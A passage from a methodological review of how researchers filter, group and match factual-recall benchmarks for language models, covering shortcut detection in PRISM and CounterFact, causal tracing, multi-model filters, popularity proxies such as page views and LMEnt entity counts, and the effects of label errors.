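The tests found a shortcut for 510 facts, or 42%. The phrasing was enough for 335, the person's name for 155, and either one alone for 20. Only the 478 better-known facts without a shortcut, or 40%, fit the description of exact recall. Some of these could still be guesses, because CounterFact has only one prompt per fact, so it can't show whether the model would give the same answer to another wording.

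Saynova and colleagues describe the 510 facts as likely to rely on heuristics in the main text, but say in an appendix only that they may do so. The appendix's wording is better supported, because the tests show only that a shortcut was available. A model may have stored Astrid Lindgren's birthplace even though it could also guess it from her name. The name test was possible for 205 facts about people and found a shortcut for 175 of them, or 85% (the paper gives 92.5%). Because the test flags so many people, a positive result is weak evidence of how the model answered.

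If shortcuts replaced stored knowledge, they should also be much more common for little-known entities. The tests found shortcuts for 47% of the facts with low popularity scores and 41% of those with high scores, a difference that could be due to chance.

Another of the paper's experiments tested directly whether the model needed the subject. The researchers added random noise to the model's representation of the subject's name and measured the fall in the probability of the original answer:

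$$\mathrm{TE}_{\text{norm}}=\frac{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{noised}}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

If the phrasing alone supplies the answer, the noise should make little difference. The answer's probability rose for 22 facts and fell by less than 40% for another 37. Those 37 include prompts in which someone "professionally plays the sport of ice" or works "in the field of quantum". The answers, "hockey" and "physics", hardly depend on who the person is.

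These 59 facts are far fewer than the 355 for which the phrasing test found a shortcut. At least 296 of the 355 lost 40% or more of their probability, so the subject usually mattered even when the phrasing pointed to the right answer. The experiment can't show how often the model guesses from names, because the noise hides the name's origin along with the person's identity.

The filter therefore lets through some facts that the model hasn't stored. The model probably gets well below 510 of these right through shortcuts that the tests can detect, and an unknown number more through lucky guesses or undetected shortcuts.

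### Where the four types differ inside the model

Causal tracing is a method for finding which activations carry the information that produces an answer. The researcher adds noise to the subject's name, then restores the original activation at one token and layer. The effect of that position is the share of the lost probability that returns:

$$\mathrm{NIE}=\frac{P_{\text{restored}}-P_{\text{noised}}}{|P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{noised}}|}$$

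For example, if noise lowers the probability of "Sweden" from 60% to 10% and restoring one activation raises it to 35%, the effect is 0.5.

Using the 1,209 facts the model knew, Meng and colleagues found that the MLPs in the middle layers played a decisive role at the last token of the subject. MLPs are the parts of each layer that process every token separately. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle-layer MLPs recall facts about the subject.

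Saynova and colleagues traced 1,000 predictions of each type in GPT-2 XL. Exact recall produced a clear peak in the same middle layers. For guesses and generic text, late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most. No position stood out for heuristics, although the paper's abstract groups them with guesses as dependent on those late layers. Support for this comes mainly from another analysis, which looked for the layers whose output already contained the answer. The two Llama 2 models gave similar results.

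The researchers then averaged the effects over a mixture of 330 exact recalls, 340 heuristics and 330 guesses. The peak in the middle layers reappeared, even though the heuristics and guesses didn't clearly show it when analysed separately. A strong effect in a third of cases can dominate an average. Meng and colleagues' conclusion could therefore be true of only part of the known set, but Saynova and colleagues don't claim to have proved this.

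They also repeated an experiment by Geva and colleagues (2023), who used CounterFact to study how information reaches the last token of a prompt. The method is to block attention from the last token to other tokens in nine neighbouring layers at a time. The table gives the approximate fall in the answer's probability for GPT-2 XL.

| Predictions | Attention to the subject blocked | Attention to other tokens blocked in early layers |
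|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics recall | Almost none | 20% |
| Generic language modelling | 7% | 50% |
| CounterFact (Geva and colleagues) | 60% | 45% |

The 20% for heuristics is for what the paper calls "non-relation" positions, which seems to be a slip for "non-subject".

Geva and colleagues' figure for the subject lies between the figures for exact recall and guesswork, as we would expect if their examples included both. The filter may therefore have made the subject look less important, and the rest of the prompt more important, than they are when the model recalls a stored fact.

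The result for heuristics is odd, because the model can't infer Japan from "Hirashima Hideyoshi" without using the name. When Saynova and colleagues analysed the shortcuts separately, blocking the subject slightly lowered the probability of answers based on names and raised it for answers based on phrasing. They don't explain the small effect, but the name may still reach the last token through other tokens or through layers that weren't blocked.

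PRISM's four types differ in how the model arrives at an answer, but also in the entities involved and whether the answer must be correct. Exact recall involves real, better-known entities and correct answers. Heuristics involve invented entities, and guesses can be wrong. The known set contains only real entities and correct answers, so a heuristic answer about a real person may look different inside the model from one in PRISM.

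The main comparison used the predictions with the highest probabilities in each group, and the last token mattered more in a comparison of those with the lowest. GPT-2 XL's 1,322 examples of exact recall also come from only 191 facts, so 1,000 examples provide much less independent evidence than 1,000 separate facts would.

A small neural network trained on the causal tracing results identified the right type in 73% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 25% for random guessing. It may partly have learned to recognise the different kinds of prompt. For GPT-2 XL, it misclassified 52 of 250 exact recalls as heuristics, so it isn't accurate enough to replace the filter for individual facts.

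A more direct test would separately trace the 510 CounterFact facts that have a shortcut and the 478 that don't. Both groups consist of correct answers about real entities, so comparing them would avoid most of these problems.

### Fitting a method on wrong answers

Some methods may not need examples that the model answers correctly. Hernandez and colleagues fitted their linear maps only on facts the model answered correctly, because they assumed the map would exist only if the model had learned the relation. Merullo and colleagues tested this on OLMo 7B. For each relation, they fitted maps on sets of eight examples where the model answered all, half or none correctly, and found no notable difference in the maps' average quality.

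This may be because the map describes a type of computation rather than a particular fact. A model that names the wrong constellation for a star has still gone from a star to a constellation, and eight such examples may be enough to estimate how it does so. Dropping the requirement that the model answer correctly also let Merullo and colleagues use the same eight examples for different models and for earlier versions of one model, which get different facts right.

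Merullo and colleagues had to leave out relations for which OLMo gave too few wrong answers, so the comparison doesn't cover the relations on which the model is most accurate. They present the results only as charts, without a statistical test.

This is compatible with PRISM's results because Merullo and colleagues changed the examples used to fit the map, while Saynova and colleagues changed the predictions they were trying to explain. A researcher could fit a linear map on wrong answers and still need to separate recall from guessing when testing the map.

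The finding suggests a filter for fitting that discards fewer facts. It would keep every fact the model answers consistently across several wordings, whether or not the answer matches the label. PRISM's test for confidence already works this way. Such a filter would keep more of the obscure entities and would not depend on Wikidata's accuracy, but it would also keep facts that the model answers confidently by using a heuristic. It is better suited to tests that compare an intervention's output with the model's own answers than to tests that compare it with the labels.

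### Filters that compare several models

Li's monotonicity rule compared the answers of six models and dropped any question that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one didn't. From smallest to largest, the models were Qwen 2.5 0.5B, three larger Qwen models, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smallest model to answer correctly determined the difficulty of each remaining question. Only seven of the 64 possible patterns of right and wrong answers pass the rule.

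The number of sound questions the rule discards depends on how often the smaller models guess correctly. If only the two largest models knew a fact and each of the other four had a 5% chance of guessing it, the rule would drop a sound question 14% of the time. Li dropped about 15% of his questions, so guessing could account for a substantial part of them.

The rule also assumes that larger models know everything smaller ones do. The six models come from three developers with different training data, so a smaller model may well have learned a fact that a larger one missed. Li reports that model size explains 91% of the variation in accuracy among 93 models with public weights. The rule may account for part of this close fit, because it removed questions on which accuracy did not rise with size.

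A model whose answers were used to select the questions can't be compared fairly with other models on them. Tier 6, the second most difficult, consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly and Kimi K2.5 didn't. Models in the Gemini 3 family score up to 94% on this tier, while GPT-5.5 Pro scores 72%. Li leaves the Gemini 3 models out of his size estimates for this reason. The selection puts Kimi K2.5 at a disadvantage, because tier 6 includes only questions that Kimi got wrong.

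A separate filter for each model avoids this problem but creates another, because the models then face different mixtures of facts. In this invented example, an intervention method succeeds on 90% of famous facts and 50% of obscure ones in both models:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Famous facts it knows | 400 | 450 |
| Obscure facts it knows | 100 | 400 |
| Successes on famous facts | 360 | 405 |
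| Successes on obscure facts | 50 | 200 |
| Method's score | 82% | 71% |

The method works equally well on both models for each kind of fact. Its overall score is lower on the large model only because that model knows more obscure facts.

Testing both models only on the facts they both know removes this difference. If the large model knows everything the small one does, the method scores 82% on both models. However, this excludes the 350 facts that only the large model knows, 300 of which are obscure.

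The subset of facts that all the compared models know can't be larger than the set the weakest model knows. If three models each know 70% of a benchmark, they share between 10% and 70% of it, or about 34% if their knowledge is unrelated. The actual overlap is probably larger than that, because models tend to know the same famous facts. Adding an old model can greatly shrink the subset. In PRISM, 580 facts passed the exact-recall tests for Llama 2 7B and 601 for Llama 2 13B, but a common subset with GPT-2 XL could contain at most 191.

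Keeping only the facts on which several models match the label removes more label errors than checking a single model, but it can't remove errors that all the models learned from the same web pages. Researchers comparing models can report each model's score on this shared subset next to its score on all the facts it knows. If a model's two scores differ, the method's success depends on which facts the filter kept.

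## What changes when entities are selected or matched by frequency?

Grouping questions by entity popularity changed a conclusion about model size. In a test of ten language models, larger models answered more questions correctly overall, but most of the gain came from questions about popular entities. Other results held after researchers matched entities on popularity. The reliability of both kinds of result depends on how well the popularity measure reflects how often entities appear in the model's training text, and on whether labels for obscure entities are as accurate as those for famous ones.

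### What does each proxy count?

Frequency means how often a model's training text mentions an entity. Many developers don't publish that text, so researchers often use a proxy.

| Proxy | What it counts | Main faults |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | Visits to the entity's Wikipedia article | Measures readers' interest, in one period and usually one language |
| Language editions | Wikipedias with an article on the entity | Ignores how much anyone has written about it |
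| Links | Links to the article from other Wikipedia pages | Misses repeated mentions on a page |
| Name count | Occurrences of the name in the training text | Mixes up namesakes and misses nicknames and pronouns |
| Entity count | Mentions that software has linked to the entity | Expensive, and requires the training text |
| Co-occurrence count | Passages that mention both the entity and the value | Depends on the label, and the passage may not state the fact |

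Mallen and colleagues introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata, in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). They measured each entity's popularity by page views instead of counting its mentions in training text, because linking every mention in billions of tokens to the right entity would have taken enormous computation and simpler counts are noisy. They also tested GPT-3, whose training text isn't public, so they couldn't have counted mentions in it.

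Page views can rise after a model's training text ends. If an obscure official becomes prime minister a year later, views of the official's article jump, but the model's training text stays the same. PRISM, for example, used page views from 2019, although GPT-2's training text ends in 2017. A researcher can reduce this problem by using views from before the cutoff.

The number of Wikipedia language editions that cover an entity can also be a poor measure of how often people write about it. A program has created huge numbers of articles about places and species in the Swedish, Cebuano and Waray editions, so a small lake can have articles in several languages even though people rarely write about it. Conversely, a writer who is often discussed in Arabic may have articles in few languages.

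Page views are counted separately for each article, so the views for Norwich in Vermont don't include those for Norwich in England, but a count of the word "Norwich" includes mentions of both.

Most of these proxies describe the entity as a whole and can't show how often texts state a particular fact about it. For example, texts that mention a famous bridge nearly always name it but seldom say when it opened. Li compared questions that ask for an entity's name with questions that ask when it was founded. For entities with 6 to 15 language editions, models gave the right name 61% of the time and the right year 53% of the time. For those with 16 or more, the figures were 73% and 47%. The last group has only 39 questions, so the drop in accuracy on years may be chance, but there is no sign that fame helped with the year as it did with the name.

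### Counting entities instead of names

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) tried to count mentions of the entity itself. They divided English Wikipedia into 10.5 million passages and combined three ways of finding mentions. Hyperlinks show which article an editor meant. Entity-linking software compares the surrounding text with descriptions of possible entities. Coreference software connects phrases such as "the team" to an earlier name.

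In the article on the American football player Josh Allen, "Buffalo" sometimes means his team, the Buffalo Bills, and sometimes the city. The software assigns each mention to the right Wikidata identifier, which a search for the word can't do.

Gottesman and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 entities, using a language model to judge whether the retrieved passages really mentioned them. Counting by entity found more correct passages than searching by name for 66% to 80% of the entities, depending on the search method. The abstract's claim that it "outperforms existing tools by as much as 80.4%" refers to this share of entities, not the number of passages found. More than 97% of the passages found by entity were correct, even when the researchers retrieved many of them. The figure fell to 84% for a search on the standard name and to 27% for a search that ignored capital letters and included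 nicknames.

Adding nicknames made the counts worse because many nicknames also refer to something else. Counting links avoids this confusion but misses most mentions, partly because Wikipedia's guidelines recommend linking only the first mention on a page. Hyperlinks supplied 115 million of the 400 million mentions in LMEnt.

The researchers then trained 12 small models on this text, so they knew exactly what each model's training data contained. On PopQA, the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer tracked accuracy more closely than page views or counts of either entity alone. The same was true of models trained on much more than Wikipedia.

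### How well do the proxies agree?

Li's results allow a rough comparison of two proxies for entity frequency, the number of language editions and English page views. Across 557 Wikidata questions, the logarithm of the number of language editions correlated at 0.50 with the share of models that answered correctly. Among 78 questions with page-view data, the logarithm of page views correlated at 0.77 with that share. When Li put both into one regression, the coefficient for language editions fell to almost zero (−0.003).

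Write *y* for the share of correct models, *p* for page views and *s* for language editions. The standardised coefficient for language editions is:

$$\beta_s=\frac{r_{sy}-r_{ps}\,r_{py}}{1-r_{ps}^2}$$

It is zero when *r*ₚₛ, the correlation between the two proxies, equals *r*ₛᵧ/*r*ₚᵧ, or 0.50/0.77 ≈ 0.65. This assumes that the 0.50 also holds for the 78 questions, which may not be true.

Two proxies with a correlation of 0.65 still rank many entities differently. If both are roughly normally distributed on a logarithmic scale and a researcher splits the entities into a popular and an obscure half, switching proxies will move about 27% of them to the other half. A result that appears under only one proxy therefore needs checking.

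### Setting a minimum popularity

The simplest way to use a proxy for frequency is to exclude entities that fall below a threshold. Gurnee and Tegmark excluded places with too few page views in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), a study of probes for coordinates and dates. Wiland and colleagues only gave preference to better-known entities in the large version of BEAR.

Setting a minimum frequency can stop obscure entities from skewing a benchmark. In LAMA's questions about continents, the answer is "Antarctica" in 72% of cases, because random sampling from Wikidata picked many tiny islands, such as Umber Island. A model that always gave that answer would therefore score 72%. Wiland and colleagues also argue that such entities give an unfair advantage to models trained on Wikipedia, since few other texts mention them.

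However, the test then provides no evidence about the excluded entities. A probe that reads the coordinates of frequently viewed places might not work on villages, and the only way to find out is to change the cutoff. The restriction also applies when others reuse the data. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used 17,381 American places and 29,503 songs, films and books from Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets to look for curved structures that represent space and time in Llama 2 7B.

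Some benchmarks set a minimum for inclusion without using a popularity measure. *SWORD* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models reject false statements in eight languages. It includes only facts whose subject, property and value all have names in every language. This reduced 788 million Wikidata statements to 2.1 million, or 0.3%. The rule makes comparisons between languages fairer, but the results describe the small part of Wikidata that is well covered in all eight.

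### Reporting results by group

A researcher can also keep obscure entities and report their results separately, as Mallen and colleagues did for models from three families. GPT-3 answered 35% of all PopQA questions correctly and GPT-Neo 20B answered 25%. On the 4,000 least popular questions, they scored 19% and 16%. GPT-3's lead was 10 points overall but only 3 on those questions, which implies a lead of about 13 points on the other 10,000.

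Wrong labels can't explain this difference. Even if half the labels for the least popular questions were wrong at random, the true lead on those questions would be only about 6 points.

Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern with a better measure, in models of 170 million to 1 billion parameters trained on the same data. Larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but size made little difference for rarer facts.

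Much larger models have since learned many facts that the 2022 models missed. In Li's data, a tenfold increase in size adds about 30 points to a model's accuracy in tier 4 of his benchmark, 22 points in tier 5 and 2 points in tier 7. But he sorted the questions into tiers by which models could answer them, so the sorting itself produces part of this pattern. Groups based on page views or text counts avoid this circularity.

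Grouping questions by frequency can also show where an overall difference comes from. The best LMEnt model scored 7.4% on PopQA, compared with 10.4% for OLMo 1B, which was trained on far more text. On questions whose subject and answer often appear together, both scored 66%. OLMo's lead therefore came from less common facts, which make up most of PopQA.

In PopQA, accuracy on questions about countries was high and unrelated to page views in every model, probably because many names contain clues to the country. A researcher who tested only these questions might conclude that popularity doesn't matter, even though the models may be recalling the country of a famous place and guessing the country of an obscure one. For other questions, the link between page views and accuracy was clearer in larger models. Overall, the correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was about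 0.4 for the strongest version of GPT-3 and 0.1 for GPT-Neo 1.3B.

The best grouping may be by how often pairs of entities appear together. Gottesman and colleagues placed a false statement such as "The capital of France is Rome" in the prompt and checked whether the model then completed the original sentence with "Rome". The model gave the new answer most often when the subject and the original answer had rarely appeared together in training. It also gave the new answer more often when that answer had rarely appeared with the subject. Neither pattern can be found from page views for France alone, because they don't measure how often France appears with each answer. These edits change only the prompt, so the result may not apply to edits of a model's weights.

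### Matching groups on popularity

If two groups of entities differ in popularity, a researcher can choose entities so that both groups have the same popularity distribution. Iferroudjene, Poggel and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Wikidata-Based Framework to Measure Cross-Lingual Bias in Multilingual Large Language Models* for WILA-PopQA, a set of questions about dead politicians, actors, writers and other creators. They wanted to know how accuracy depends on the language of the question and the language the person used.

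They sorted the people in each of nine language groups by their number of Wikipedia editions, in bins five editions wide. From each bin they took as many people per language as the smallest group could supply. If *n* with the subscripts ℓ and *b* is the number of people in language group ℓ and bin *b*, the matched size of each group is:

$$N=\sum_b \min_{\ell}\, n_{\ell,b}$$

This left 231 people per language. The English group lost 96% of its 6,075 people and the Chinese group lost 13% of its 267, so the matched set has roughly the popularity profile of the Chinese and Hindi groups. None are truly obscure, because everyone in the data had at least nine editions.

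Language effects remained after matching. Across 12 models, the language of the question accounted for 63% of the variation in scores for birthplaces and 91% for occupations. Asking in the person's own language didn't reliably raise scores. Questions about people who used Arabic had the lowest scores.

Only the last of these results needed matching. Every person appears with questions in all nine languages, so the people's popularity can't explain a difference between Arabic and English questions. Matching rules out the number of editions as an explanation for the low scores of people who used Arabic, but it doesn't rule out frequency. An Arabic writer and an English writer may each have 20 editions, but the English writer may appear far more often in the training text. Iferroudjene and colleagues suggest that the remaining differences reflect the models' training data. Their results are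 for the matched people, so they don't show whether the unmatched groups would have led to a different conclusion.

Matching could also improve tests of truth probes, which can score well by detecting familiar entities. If a researcher pairs each correct answer with a wrong one about an entity with similar page views, page views would predict which answer is correct no better than guessing. A probe that still scored well would have to be using something else.

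### Adding frequency to a regression

Matching discards data, while a regression can use all of it. The researcher estimates how an outcome *y*, such as whether a probe is correct, depends on the logarithm of frequency *f* and on the characteristic of interest *x*:

$$y_i=\beta_0+\beta_1\log(1+f_i)+\beta_2x_i+\varepsilon_i$$

The coefficient β₂ measures the association between *x* and the outcome among entities of equal frequency, if the equation has the right form. The logarithm keeps a few extremely famous entities from dominating the fit.

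When Li added page views to his regression, the number of language editions no longer helped to predict what models know.

A poor proxy removes only part of the effect of frequency. Let *r* be the correlation between *x* and true frequency, and *q* the correlation between the proxy and true frequency. If *x* has no effect of its own and the proxy's errors are random, the share of its apparent effect that survives the correction is:

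$$\frac{1-q^2}{1-q^2r^2}$$

With *q* = 0.65 and *r* = 0.5, about 65% of the effect survives, and the researcher would report it as an effect "after controlling for popularity" even though it is entirely due to frequency. Matching on the same proxy has the same weakness, so a surviving effect is most convincing when it also appears with a better measure of frequency.

### When obscure entities have worse labels

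With all these methods, label errors can look like an effect of popularity. Suppose a probe chooses among hundreds of countries, so it almost never matches a wrong label by chance. Its measured accuracy is then its true accuracy multiplied by the share of correct labels. The numbers below are invented.

| | Popular entities | Obscure entities | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
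| Wrong labels | 2% | 15% | |
| Measured accuracy | 88.2% | 59.5% | 28.7 points |

The labels account for 8.7 of the 28.7 points, or about 30% of the measured gap. The probe is worse on obscure entities, but by less than the test scores indicate.

There is little evidence on how error rates vary with popularity. The BEAR audit didn't split its results by popularity. Li's obscure questions had more faults than the facts in that audit, but he used different properties and counted ambiguous names as faults. His automated check for shared names flagged mostly questions in the harder tiers, but nearly all the questions it covered were in those tiers. It is plausible that obscure entities have more errors, because fewer editors look at their pages. However, nobody appears to have measured the difference for the same type of fact.

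Co-occurrence counts create a further problem because, unlike page views and entity counts, they depend on the label. If Wikidata gives the wrong founding year for a college, few texts will mention the college together with that year. The fact then counts as rare even if hundreds of texts give the correct year. Wrong labels therefore collect in the low-frequency group, where they lower measured accuracy and make frequency seem more important than it is.

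A researcher can correct for label errors by auditing each group separately and dividing the group's measured accuracy by its share of correct labels. In the example, 59.5% divided by 0.85 gives the true 70%. However, an audit that finds 15 errors in 100 obscure facts is compatible with error rates from 9% to 23%, and so with true accuracies from 66% to 78%. Auditing equal numbers of popular and obscure facts would waste effort if most errors are among the obscure ones.

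### Can a correction remove too much?

Controlling for frequency makes sense when frequency is a confounder, as when a truth probe detects familiar names instead of truth. But frequency may also be one reason a model represents a fact well, and controlling for it can then remove the difference the researcher wanted to study.

Suppose a probe gets the country right for 90% of frequently mentioned cities and 60% of rarely mentioned ones, in every part of the world. Suppose also that 80% of the American cities and 30% of the African ones are frequently mentioned. The probe's accuracy is then 84% for American cities and 69% for African ones. The gap disappears when the American and African cities are matched by frequency.

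Both results are correct. The unmatched comparison shows that the model's representations are less reliable for African cities, which matters to anyone who uses the model there, and the matched comparison shows that frequency explains the difference. A researcher who reported only the matched result might wrongly conclude that the representations are equally reliable for both regions.

When frequency and the quality of a representation are closely related, a regression may not be able to separate them. If a researcher used both co-occurrence and the causality score of a linear map to predict a third quantity, the correlation of 0.82 that Merullo and colleagues found between them would increase the standard error of each coefficient by a factor of:

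$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-0.82^2}}\approx1.75$$

With only 24 relations, a real effect of the linear map could easily look like no effect. It is therefore more informative to report results with and without the correction and to state the assumed role of frequency.

### Invented entities as a comparison

The invented people that PRISM used to study shortcuts could also provide a zero-frequency baseline for a probe. If a probe assigns Japan to 80% of obscure Japanese people and to 70% of invented people with similar names, most of its success on the real people could come from their names.

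The comparison works only if the invented names resemble the real ones. Even an invented name is never completely new to a model, because its parts occur elsewhere in the training text. It may also belong to a real person. If the training text is available, researchers should search it for the invented names before using them.

Invented entities can also help show whether frequency is a cause. A researcher can write facts about imaginary people, randomly choose how often each fact appears, and train a model on them. Frequency then has no connection to fame, region or type of fact. Gottesman and colleagues cite several studies that trained models on artificial facts, including Chang et al. (2024), who inserted them into the training text, and Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who used artificial biographies.

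Such data also avoid the flaws of a knowledge base, because the researcher writes the facts and knows every correct answer. Each name can be unique, and no fact changes unless the researcher changes it. But artificial texts are usually more uniform than real ones. In LMEnt, the 1-billion-parameter model was more accurate on common facts when the training text named both entities instead of using phrases such as "the 47th president". If artificial biographies always repeat the full name, models may need fewer mentions to learn a fact from them than from ordinary text.
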